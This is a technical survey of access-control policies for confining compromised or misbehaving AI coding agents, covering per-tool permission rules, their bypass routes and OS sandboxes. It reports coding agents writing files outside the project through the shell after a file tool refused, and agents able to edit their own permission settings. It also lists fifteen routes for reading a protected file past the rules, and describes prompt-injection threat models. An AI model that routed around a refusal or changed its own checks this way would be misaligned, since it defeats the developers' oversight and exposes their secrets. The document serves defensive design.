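# Access-control policies for confining compromised or misbehaving AI agents

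## What an agent can reach, and the basic ideas of access control

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with what each person or program may read, change, run or send. Most of its ideas date from the 1960s and 1970s, when many users first shared one machine, and they now have a new use in AI agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's short definition of an agent, which is that it "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action.

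An agent's tools can edit files, send messages and run commands, usually with all the permissions of the person who started the agent. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which is text in a file, page or message that the agent reads and then follows as if it were an instruction. Designers assume that an attacker chooses a compromised agent's actions, whatever the agent's instructions say. A misbehaving agent does harm through error or through aims of its own, with no outside attacker. Better training may make both rarer. In the cases that remain, access control limits what an agent can do when its own judgement can't be relied on as a safeguard.

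### A coding agent and its surroundings

A coding agent might work on a developer's laptop, in a project directory that holds source code. A secrets file elsewhere in the developer's home directory contains passwords and the keys to the company's cloud account. The agent can download libraries from a package registry, a public server where programmers publish code for others to reuse. It can also read and post comments on an issue tracker, where users of the software report bugs. It has a shell, a program that starts other programs in response to text commands. The developer asks the agent to fix the bug in the newest issue, run the tests, and post a comment when they pass.

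Everything on this list has an ordinary use in that job. Even the secrets file may have one, if the tests log in to a database. But strangers write the issues and publish the packages, and anyone on the internet can read the comments.

### The path of one tool call

In the agent loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, a request first goes to the agent runtime, the conventional program around the model. The runtime combines the session history, any stored memory and the descriptions of the available tools into a system prompt, which it sends to the model with the request. The model returns structured text, which the runtime parses. If the runtime finds a tool call, it runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps.

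The one call that runs the tests starts as text, which changes nothing on the laptop. The runtime reads a tool name and an argument from it, here a command line, and the tool passes the command line to a shell. The shell fills in variables and abbreviations and starts the test program as a new process, which may start further processes. None of these processes goes back through the runtime, but each must make a system call to open a file or a network connection. A system call is a request to the operating-system kernel, which grants or refuses it. If the connection leads off the laptop, the data passes through any gateway the network has and arrives at a server with its own access rules.

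A check can sit at any of these points, and its position fixes what information it has to work with.

| Point on the path | What a check there can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime, after it parses the model's output | Tool name, arguments, the conversation so far | Whatever the shell and its child processes do next |
| The tool itself | Arguments in the tool's own terms, such as the file to edit | The same file when another tool opens it |
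| The shell | The command line after the shell has filled it in | What the started programs do internally |
| The kernel | Each file opened, connection made and process started | The request in the conversation that led to it |
| Network gateway or remote server | Destination, and sometimes content, of outgoing data | Anything that stays on the laptop |

Many agents carry files of standing instructions, some of them about security. The table omits these because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, only the model puts them into effect, so later text in the conversation can override them. They also examined OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant, and three similar open-source agents. In all four, the code that controls file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so a fault in the text-processing code endangers the file-access controls. The study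 excluded coding agents because their tools and environments are more tightly controlled. The finding therefore does not carry over directly to the developer's laptop, although the agent there runs the same loop.

Where to put a check also depends on where someone can write a sensible rule. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. Rules about clicks break easily, and rules in broad human terms may have no mechanism to enforce them. The paper points to ceLLMate, which checks the browser's web requests, because any sequence of clicks that affects a site must reach it as a request with a readable meaning. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works at a lower level, that of system calls. It runs the agent on a user-space kernel, a program that handles most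 system calls in place of the real kernel, and attaches hooks that monitor the calls as they occur.

### Ambient authority and least privilege

When a process on an ordinary laptop tries to open a file, the kernel checks which user account the process runs under. The runtime, the shell and the test program all run under the developer's account, so any of them can open the secrets file. Permissions that a program holds because of who started it, whether or not its task needs them, are called ambient authority.

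Older software has the same problem. Course notes from Stanford University give the example of Symantec AntiVirus 10. A virus scanner has to read all of a user's files, and a flaw in this one let a remote attacker run any code with the scanner's access.

The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists it among eight design principles, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone has misused a privilege. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Mistakes are then easier to notice because they tend to block legitimate access and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends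 to allow unwanted access that normal use may never reveal. On the laptop, a rule that forbids the secrets file by name does not protect a second key file that the developer creates next month.

Applying least privilege requires knowing what a task needs. A phone app's developer knows this and declares the permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent's task is specified only by a sentence in natural language. In their example, a browser agent is asked to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. It needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. Wiping the agent's context and working out a new policy is safe but discards useful information. Adjusting the policy without wiping the context keeps that information, but a stranger's text is still in the context when the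 policy changes. They list this as an open research problem.

### The reference monitor

The reference monitor came out of US Air Force planning in the early 1970s. The Air Force wanted one computer to serve people with different security clearances, some of whom would write and run their own programs. Commercial systems had controls, but these were designed only with accidents in mind. The reference monitor was proposed as a single component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a table that has a row for each subject (a user or program that acts) and a column for each object (a file, program or device). Each cell lists the permitted kinds of access.

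Such a component must meet three conditions. The programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must run on every access. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. Any program exempted from the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard.

A language model meets none of these conditions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. An attacker can use automated search to find the remaining 1% and exploit it. Ordinary code in the runtime does better. Pirch and colleagues compare the runtime to a kernel and the tools to system calls, which is useful for spotting missing safeguards. The comparison fails for the shell, because a kernel controls every process's access to the disk, whereas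 a runtime controls only the model's access to its tools. If the runtime keeps its rules in a file that the shell can edit, it also fails the first condition. *The Inevitability of Failure* (Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, 1998), written at the US National Security Agency, had already called it a flawed assumption that applications can provide adequate security on top of the existing mechanisms of mainstream operating systems.

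The kernel runs on every file access, but Linux is far too large for anyone to verify in full. Lu and colleagues cite its vulnerabilities as a reason to place a smaller layer between the agent and the kernel. Complete mediation, as Saltzer and Schroeder describe it, also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. But as long as the agent runs under the developer's account, the kernel cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's.

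### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, recorded statistics in a file in a system directory. The staff gave it a licence to write anywhere in that directory so that it could update this file. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write there, and the debugging output wiped out the billing information.

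The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote there on the user's behalf. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its caller and is led by the caller to use it for the caller's purposes. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to state which one a given request relied on. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have helped, because users sometimes had good reason to send output to another directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. The staff added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

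Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable token that both designates an object and carries the right to use it. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file. Users with no right to the billing file have no capability for it, so they can't make the compiler overwrite it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a Unix version in which a launcher with little authority opens the debug file and passes the open file to the compiler, which has no ambient authority to misuse.

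The coding agent is also a deputy, because it can read the secrets file and the stranger who wrote the issue cannot. But capabilities help less here than in the Tymshare case. Tymshare's programmers knew which of the compiler's writes served the user and which served the company, and only lacked a way to express it. In an agent's list of messages, the developer's request and the stranger's issue are the same kind of text, and the model may act on either. If the agent has one capability for the secrets file and another for the issue tracker, both granted for good reasons, it has enough access to leak the secrets.

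### Who may pass access on, and where data can go

Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file, or a program acting for the owner, can give others access to it. File permissions work this way on most personal computers. The Stanford University notes illustrate the weakness with a private file that only one group of friends can read, since any friend can mail a copy to an enemy. An agent running under the developer's account can also change the permissions on the developer's files. Under mandatory access control, a central policy decides who gets access, and neither users nor their programs can loosen it. An administrator can then let a program read a file but forbid it to disclose the contents, usually by labeling files and processes.

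Stopping disclosure is harder than stopping access. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else owns, and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to its owner. Wrong answers from the service at least give the customer evidence of a problem, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson's list of possible leaks includes obvious ones, such as a file left in the owner's directory or a message to another process. It also includes less obvious ones, in which the program encodes data in the bill for the service or in the load on the machine, which another process can observe.

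Lampson's confinement rule is transitive: every program that a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would also be safe, but he considers that impractical. For the coding agent, the transitive rule covers the shell, the tests and every package it installs. Blocking individual channels does not achieve the same confinement, as the Stanford University notes show with the virus scanner. If the scanner is denied network access, it can pass data to the program that downloads virus updates. If messages between the two are blocked, they can still exchange data through a shared temporary directory.

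Like the bill, a comment on the issue tracker can leak data. The agent has to post the comment, which can contain a password, either openly or in code. Lampson would let the caller determine what goes into legitimate channels like this one, so the developer would fix the comment's wording. For covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, he would have the supervisor (the operating system) hold the program to the caller's specification, though he acknowledges that this may take substantial resources. A caller who can accept some leakage may limit its rate instead.

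### Three threats and the assumptions each one leaves standing

A designer has the most to rely on when an agent only makes mistakes, because those mistakes aren't aimed at getting past the access controls. A rule that catches nine in ten wrong deletions prevents roughly nine tenths of the harm, and the past rate of mistakes is some guide to the future rate. The agent's own log may be inaccurate, but it isn't written to deceive. However, an agent that is refused may try another route simply to finish its task, and repeated attempts start to resemble a search for gaps. Saltzer and Schroeder left features that only prevent mistakes out of their definition of protection, and thought it wrong to call a system secure because it has them.

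Under prompt injection, a designer can't rely on failures being rare, because an attacker looks for the rare case on purpose. The designer can still assume that the agent's actions stem from the developer's request until the agent reads something an outsider could have written, so a policy may be looser before that moment than after it. Memory from earlier sessions weakens this assumption, since it may already contain an outsider's text. An attacker who wants secrets also needs a way to send them out, so a designer can concentrate on those routes. Recognising the injection itself is a poor basis for a policy. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents are supposed to pick up instructions as they work, for instance from tool documentation, and that an agent that follows a link from one issue to another may be doing what the user hoped.

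An agent that pursues aims of its own can't be trusted even before it reads a stranger's text. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour later, and the agent can do harm without sending anything to anyone. The designer can still rely on whatever lies outside the agent's reach: the hardware, the component that enforces the policy, and the people who write it. Lu and colleagues assume that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and "will eventually be lured to become malicious". "Lured" refers to outside input, but a policy that holds under these assumptions also holds when the agent turns malicious for another reason. Such a policy will be stricter than an agent that only makes mistakes would require, so the user will get less work done.

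### The damage bound

The worst case can serve as a measure. The damage bound of a policy is the set of effects that the policy leaves reachable when the agent's choices are the worst possible. For a policy P and a given starting state of the machine,

D(P) = { e : there is a sequence of requests that P allows and that brings about the effect e }.

The sequence includes requests from every process that the agent starts. An effect belongs to the set however unlikely it is, even if the agent would produce it only once in a million runs.

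If the coding agent is limited only by the permissions of the developer's user account, it could publish any file the developer can read, delete any file the developer can delete, and do anything the cloud keys allow on the company's servers.

Two permissions can together allow a leak that neither allows alone. An agent that can both read the secrets file and post comments can publish the secrets, but it can't with only one of those permissions. Lu and colleagues' formal model therefore counts a sensitive file as leaked if the agent may both read it and write to an outbound connection, whether or not it has done either. To prevent this, a fixed policy must permanently withhold one of the two permissions. Their alternative is a policy that depends on the agent's history, in which the agent keeps its outbound connections until it reads a sensitive file and loses them from then on.

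What an agent can reach also includes anything it could access by changing the policy. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking both O'Hara's present permissions and whether O'Hara can change who has access to X, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. The same questions apply to an agent that can edit its own configuration file.

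A damage bound is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. Lu and colleagues assume that their user-space kernel and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, and admit that no such software or hardware exists in practice. They also exclude denial of service and attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit the internal workings of processors. Any useful policy also permits some harm. An agent allowed to edit source code can add a bug to it, and an agent allowed to write its own comments can post a false one. Only a policy that permits nothing has an empty bound, so comparing policies has to include the work each one prevents.

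### How widely a rule applies and how long it lasts

A rule for an agent may cover one tool, a process and everything it starts, or the whole system. It may apply for one call, for one task, or permanently. Scope and duration are independent, and there are examples of every combination in the coding agent's rules.

| | One call | One task | Permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | The developer approves a single command | The comment tool may post only to the newest issue until the fix is ready | The file editor may never write outside the project directory |
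| One process tree | A single test run gets no network | The shell and its children may contact the package registry during this job | No program that the agent starts may ever open the secrets file |
| Whole system | The developer approves a single upload, whichever program makes it | No process may alter the secrets file while the agent works | No program may ever send the contents of the secrets file off the laptop |

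A task policy is written for a single request and lasts only until that request is finished. A global policy covers every tool and process and stays in force across tasks and sessions. Rules that cover only some tools fail when the agent can get the same effect another way, such as by using the shell to make an edit that the file editor blocks. If harm spans two tasks, a policy that ends with the first won't prevent it. For example, a script that the agent leaves in the project directory today may run next week under different permissions.

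Long-lasting permissions can outlive the reasons for granting them. Saltzer and Schroeder urge scepticism towards systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because every remembered result has to be updated when authority changes. An approval that a developer gives once "for this session" is one such result. Withdrawing it raises a problem they describe with the example of an owner who revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose data that the owner has just realised is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may wreck the work in progress.

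## Permission rules attached to individual tools

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let users write permission rules for individual tools. The runtime checks these rules before it runs a tool, so it can block a call without support from the operating system. But each rule covers only the tool it names, and most agents have several tools that can access the same file.

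### How the runtime decides on a call

A rule in Claude Code is a tool's name, optionally followed by a pattern in parentheses. The lines below come from an example in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Bash is the shell tool, and an asterisk stands for any text.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

With these rules, the agent can run the project's own scripts (`npm run`) and record changes to the code (`git commit`) without asking, but it can't send those changes to a shared server (`git push`). The developer from the earlier example could add `Read(~/secrets.env)` to the deny list to stop the file-reading tool from opening the secrets file.

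There is also a third list, for calls that need the user's confirmation. Claude Code goes through the lists in a fixed order, so for a call c:

decision(c) =
- deny, if any deny rule matches c
- otherwise ask, if any ask rule matches c
- otherwise allow, if any allow rule matches c
- otherwise the default of the session's mode

A rule gets no priority for being more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for every command of Amazon's cloud program also blocks a listing command that an allow rule names exactly. Users can also install hooks, which are scripts that the runtime runs at fixed points. A hook can refuse a call before the runtime checks the rule lists, but Anthropic notes that a hook's approval does not bypass the deny and ask rules.

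Products check permission rules in different orders. Docker's agent program checks allow rules before ask rules, according to the company's *Permissions* documentation. If a developer allows all git commands but lists pushes under ask, Claude Code stops for confirmation before a push, whereas Docker's program pushes immediately because it reaches the allow rule first. OpenAI's Codex applies the strictest matching rule, which gives the same result as Claude Code's order. However, OpenAI defines "allow" as running the command without a prompt and outside the sandbox, the operating-system limits that normally apply to it. A rule set copied from one agent to another can therefore permit more than its author intended.

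When no rule matches, Claude Code's Manual mode asks the user, except for a built-in set of read-only commands. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions now start in auto mode instead, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Docker's program first labels each unmatched call as safe, destructive or unknown, and the mode then determines the answer:

| Docker's mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
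|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Balanced | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Restricted | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Autonomous | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Restricted mode comes closest to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, and Docker intends it for runs that nobody watches.

Whether per-tool rules amount to mandatory access control depends on who can change them. In Claude Code, a deny rule at any level, from one project to a whole company, overrides an allow rule at any other level. Administrators can also deploy managed settings that users can't override. But on a machine with neither managed settings nor a company login, an installed extension of the type Anthropic calls a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block. If a downloaded project includes its own rules, Claude Code applies the deny rules immediately because they only restrict, but in an interactive session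 it applies the allow rules only after the user confirms that they trust the folder.

### Matching a command by its text

A file tool receives the path as a separate argument, but the shell tool receives a line of text, so the runtime has to work out what will run. Claude Code splits a chained command into its parts and runs it without a prompt only if an allow rule or the built-in read-only list covers each part. A deny rule needs to match only one part. Similarly, when a file is a link to another file, an allow rule must match both the link and the file it leads to, while a deny rule needs to match only one of them.

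The rule still matches the text of a command, and differently written commands can start the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Patterns that match a command's arguments are even more fragile. A pattern for one website's address does not match a command that puts an option first, keeps the address in a variable or reaches the site through a redirect. The user gets an extra prompt when an allow rule fails to match in this way, but when a deny rule fails to match, the remaining rules and the default determine whether the command runs.

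An allow rule can also permit more than it appears to. The allowed `npm run` command starts the project's scripts, which the agent has permission to edit. The rule controls whether a script may start, but not what it does once running.

### Checks along a route and routes to a file

Per-tool rules can restrict some tools more than others. In Manual mode, for example, Claude Code prompts the user before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the session started. Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt, so an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can.

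Rules for reading and editing cover both the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands, but not a script that opens a file directly or a search of the file's directory that does not name the file. Similarly, a rule that limits the web-fetching tool to certain sites does not restrict the shell's network programs.

A simple piece of logic explains why such gaps matter so much. Let a route be any way for the agent to get at an object such as a file. Then:

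- a route is open if every check on it lets the request through
- an object is protected if no route to it is open

A permission check can restrict only the route it is on, while a new tool can add routes to an effect but never removes existing ones. The effect stays in the damage bound as long as any route to it is open, however well checks guard the others.

Suppose the coding agent has three tools that can read the secrets file, and the developer writes rules for two of them.

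| Tool | Rule for the secrets file | Can the agent read the file this way? |
|---|---|---|
| File reader | Deny | No |
| Search tool | Deny | No |
| Shell | None, because the tests need it | Yes |

A compromised agent can use the shell to do what the two deny rules were meant to prevent. An approval prompt on the file reader would not help, because the file reader is already blocked. The developer could add a rule against shell commands that name the secrets file, but a test script could still open the file. With tool rules alone, the only certain way to prevent access through the shell is to remove the shell, but then the agent can't run the tests.

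The two rules are worth more against an agent that only makes mistakes, provided that it gives up when a tool refuses.

### Where three coding agents check paths

Agents do not always give up when blocked. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and tested where each agent enforces its limits. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, each in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls, which shows what the runtime blocks regardless of what a model chooses. In others, a real model, the same for all three agents, carried out the task five times.

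In one experiment, agents tried to write a file outside the project directory. In default mode and the mode that accepts file edits, each agent relied on a different control. Bypass mode skips approvals.

| Agent | Control in default and edit modes | File tool in bypass mode | Shell in bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approval prompt | Writes the file | Writes the file |
| Codex CLI | Sandbox enforced by the kernel | Writes the file | Writes the file |
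| Gemini CLI | Path check in the file tool | Refuses | Writes the file |

For Claude Code and Codex CLI, the bypass results mostly confirm that the mode turns off their controls. Gemini CLI's result is more informative because its path check stayed on and the file still ended up outside the project. In all five runs with the real model, the model wrote the file through the shell without an attacker involved, four times after the file tool had refused. The sample is small, and Li and colleagues calculate that five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

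Network access had the same gap. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check an address before contacting it, but a scripted shell command reached an internal server under all three agents. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the server in all five runs, Gemini CLI's reached it in one, and Claude Code's never tried. Since the model was the same, Li and colleagues suspect that the agents' different instructions and tools caused the variation, though they did not separate these factors. A designer can't rely on an agent not trying, because an attacker's text could change what the model attempts.

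In bypass mode, each agent could also write to the settings file that holds its own permission rules, and Gemini CLI could also do so in edit mode. The experiment did not establish whether an agent then adopts the changed settings. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent (a second agent that the first one starts) could write outside the project if and only if its parent could.

Codex now offers named permission profiles that aren't tied to one tool. As OpenAI's *Permissions* describes, each profile sets which files local commands can read or write and which network destinations they can contact.

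### Fifteen ways to read a protected file

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) maps the routes to a single file in more detail. Roy uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow, and some of the program's files hold unpublished or licensed models. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. Both run under the same user account, and the agent's shell starts the compiler.

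Roy listed fifteen ways in which the protected text could reach the agent and worked out which controls would refuse each one. The permission rules and the sandbox covered different sets of routes:

| Refused by | Routes | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and sandbox | 2 | A plain read with a listed command; a program that re-encodes the file as text |
| Sandbox only | 7 | An interpreter that opens the file; the file under another name; a listed program started in an unlisted way |
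| Rules only | 1 | The agent's built-in file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | A build recipe; the compiler; the version history; a hook; a connected tool server |

The rules thus cover three routes, the sandbox covers nine, and together they cover ten. In a table published by the University of Vermont, the sandbox likewise governs shell commands and their child processes but not the built-in reading tool. The container stopped nothing because the protected files are inside the project the agent works on. The agent's instruction file also stopped nothing, because it contains Roy's full rule but does not enforce it.

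Each of the five uncovered routes uses a program that the rules already permit. The compiler matters most to Roy because it must read the protected files for the build to work, and with some settings a compiler prints its input instead of translating it. None of the controls can identify which program is reading a file or where the text will end up, so none can express Roy's rule.

Most of the table rests on reasoning rather than testing. Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes, both with decoy files, and saw both refused. The table has 60 entries, one for each route under each of four controls. Four come directly from the rule set, five restate Anthropic's documentation, 21 are inferences, and 30 follow from how the container and the instruction file work. Nobody else checked the classification. Ten out of fifteen is not a success rate, because each row stands for a whole class of commands.

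Some entries may also be out of date. Roy lists reading a file through shell redirection as not covered by the rules, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code checks redirected files against the reading rules. Roy expects such details to change with each release, but holds that matching a command's text will never be the same as checking a file when it is opened. Roy also cites similar gaps acknowledged by other vendors. GitHub states that its content exclusion does not work in Copilot's agent mode, and Cursor states that its ignore file can't block access through the terminal.

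Roy's deny list needed steady upkeep. It protected only two paths, a directory and a file, but grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added none, but it blocked fifteen commands for the file that had been blocked only for the directory. The rule language has no way to specify that two targets need the same protection, so Roy now generates the rules from one inventory. The fall in new names shows that ordinary use had stopped turning up unlisted commands, but an attacker would be searching for them.

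The rules also stopped legitimate work. In seven weeks of sessions, Roy counted 64 refused commands, 54 of which were chains in which only one part broke a rule. In one typical chain, the agent tried to delete an old build, configure a new one and compile it, and the rule against deletion blocked all three steps. Only four refusals concerned protected files. The counts come from one user and one project, so they can't establish a general rate.

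### What only a rule at the tool can use

Per-tool rules work much better for remote services. When the coding agent posts a comment, the laptop's kernel handles an encrypted connection to the issue tracker, and at that level a request to read an issue looks much like a request to delete one. A rule attached to the tool can check the operation, the issue number and the text of the comment. Rules on other tools can likewise check the recipient of an email, the amount of a payment or the branch that a push would change.

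Many agents reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. In one of Docker's examples, the rules allow every GitHub tool whose name begins with "get", "list" or "search" and refuse those that delete or close something. Docker's rules can also require several arguments to match at once. Claude Code's rules are stricter about arguments. Its deny and ask rules can test a single argument of a built-in tool, but its allow rules can't, because a call with one acceptable value may still be unsafe, such as a payment to the right person for the wrong amount.

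Some agents rely on a tool's provider to mark which calls need approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before calling a connected tool marked "destructive", even if it is also marked "read-only". This protects the user only if the provider marks its tools correctly.

A rule on one tool can also leave other routes to a remote service open. If the secrets file contains a key for the issue tracker, a program started from the shell can contact the tracker directly, and no rule on the comment tool will affect it. Anthropic's cloud sessions remove that route for GitHub by keeping the GitHub credentials out of the virtual machine where the agent runs. A proxy adds them to outgoing requests. The proxy refuses to delete branches, and GitHub applies the repository's branch rules to each push. These checks are hard to avoid because only requests that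 pass through the proxy carry the credentials.

Per-tool rules are also easy to read when there are few of them, and a team can keep them alongside its source code and review changes to them like any other edit. But a deny rule can fail to block what it appears to block, a danger that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of prohibitions. In Claude Code, a path that begins with a single slash does not start at the top of the disk, so a deny rule for `/secrets/**` in a user's personal settings protects a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory. Claude Code also accepts a rule that denies the search tool a particular path, but never applies it to searches, because they follow the rules for reading files.

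Docker says its permissions help prevent accidents but "should not be relied upon as a security boundary for untrusted agents".

### Rules over attributes, and fixed tiers

A rule based on a tool's name and arguments applies to one call at a time. Attribute-based access control also takes into account who is making the request and under what circumstances. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for agents. A client placed between the agent and its tools sends each call to a separate server, which decides whether to allow it, deny it or refer it to a person. A policy can use the agent's identity, the tool's attributes and arguments, the target address and the session history. For example, a company could use the history to require a review of each email once the agent has read a customer's record, similar to the history-dependent policy that Lu and colleagues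 propose.

Because AgentGuard's server is separate, the policy need not be stored on the agent's machine, and one policy can govern many agents. Connecting an agent takes about ten lines of code. But like Progent and Conseca, which fit their rules to a single request, AgentGuard works on tool calls and cannot control what a shell command does once it has started. Some of its checks also use a language model, which makes them less predictable than ordinary rules. Luo and colleagues compare its features with those of ten other systems but do not report how many attacks it stops or how many tasks it causes to fail.

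Fixed tiers are a simpler alternative, in which each agent gets one of a few ready-made sets of tools. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, defines five:

| Tier | Purpose | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploration and review | No |
| Scribe | Writing within declared folders | No |
| Operations | Version control and deployment | Yes |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Yes |
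| Orchestrator | Coordination, with unrestricted tools | Yes |

The installer rejects any agent whose definition requests more permissions than its tier allows, which catches the mistake before the agent runs. After installation, enforcement depends on the product. Claude Code rejects calls to tools outside the declared list, but Madatha found little or no enforcement of an agent definition's permissions in Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode or Kiro. In a survey of 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories, fewer than 1% declared permissions, compared with 33% of the files that define automated builds on GitHub. The first figure is only indicative because it rests on a fragile detection program and 31 confirmed cases.

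Only the readonly and scribe tiers have no shell, so their tool lists come close to actually limiting what the agent can reach. An agent that fixes a bug and runs the tests needs the specialist tier. That tier's shell can start programs with all the permissions of the developer's account, unless a control below the tools restricts those programs.

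## Operating-system sandboxes around the whole agent

A sandbox limits the files, network addresses and system calls available to a process and its children. If the coding agent's runtime starts the shell inside a sandbox, the kernel applies the same limits to the shell, the tests and anything the tests start. Unlike a per-tool rule, these limits cover a test script that opens the secrets file directly. But the kernel has no information about why a process makes a request, so one set of limits has to suit everything the process tree does.

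### How a sandbox confines a process tree

The runtime sets up the limits before the command starts, usually through a small program called a launcher. On Linux, a sandbox that used all the common mechanisms would work roughly like this:

1. The launcher creates a child process, which waits before running the command.
2. The launcher gives the child its own view of the file system, built from selected parts of the real one. It can make some parts read-only, and any path it leaves out does not exist for the child.
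3. The child hands the kernel a set of Landlock rules. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. From then on, the kernel checks file access against these rules as well as the ordinary file permissions.
4. The child installs a system-call filter through another Linux feature, seccomp. The kernel then refuses calls that the command should never need, such as mounting a disk.
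5. The launcher cuts the child off from the network except for one connection to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy forwards requests to approved destinations and refuses the rest.
6. The child runs the command.

The kernel applies these limits to the process and every process it starts. Landlock and seccomp let a process add limits but never remove them, so a program that a test script downloads and runs is at least as confined as the shell that started the script.

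Most products use only some of these mechanisms. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux uses the launcher bubblewrap, which relies mainly on the restricted view of the file system. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, in which the kernel checks operations against a list of rules. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox of the same name that uses Landlock and seccomp and needs no separate view of the file system.

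A Landlock rule grants access to a directory and everything beneath it. No rule can then exclude particular files in that tree, such as those whose names end in `.env`. The developer can instead grant access to the permitted files and subdirectories one by one, but this blocks any new ones until someone adds them. Moving the sensitive files out of the tree is simpler, if nothing depends on their location. Roy's licensed models would be hard to exclude with Landlock because they are stored among the source files that the agent works on.

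### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the Claude Code sandbox, argues that neither kind of limit works without the other. For the coding agent, the four combinations look like this:

| | Network limited | Network open |
|---|---|---|
| **Files limited** | The agent can change the project and send what it reads to approved sites | The agent can send what it reads to anyone and download any program |
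| **Files open** | The agent can alter a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs | The agent can do anything the developer's account can |

Some files on a laptop, such as the shell's start-up file, contain commands that run automatically. If a sandboxed process can edit the start-up file, it can add commands that run outside the sandbox, with full network access, the next time the developer opens a shell. The sandbox therefore needs to limit writing to prevent this kind of escape, as well as limit reading to protect secrets.

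Even with both limits in place, the agent can still edit a project script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox.

Programs on the same machine can also communicate through local sockets, which are neither ordinary files nor internet connections. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation warns that access to some sockets amounts to access to the whole computer, because the service at the other end has far more authority than the sandboxed process. Such a service can become a confused deputy, using its authority on the sandboxed process's behalf.

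### Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only inside the directory where the session started. It can connect only to approved sites, and a proxy prompts the user when the command tries a new one. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic wanted fewer prompts partly because people who see many stop reading them closely.

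The 84% figure measures the reduction in permission prompts, and the announcement doesn't say how many users or sessions it covers. Much of the reduction follows from the design, since one of the sandbox's two modes runs sandboxed commands without asking. The figure does show that most of the commands Claude Code used to ask permission for could run within the sandbox's limits, but it doesn't show how many attacks those limits stop.

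The announcement also claims that a compromised Claude Code cannot steal the keys a developer uses to log in to servers. That protection depends largely on the network limit, because Anthropic's documentation gives sandboxed commands read access to the entire computer by default, except for certain denied directories. A compromised agent could therefore read the developer's secrets file and would lack only a way to send it out. The documentation shows how to close the home directory and reopen the project:

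```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

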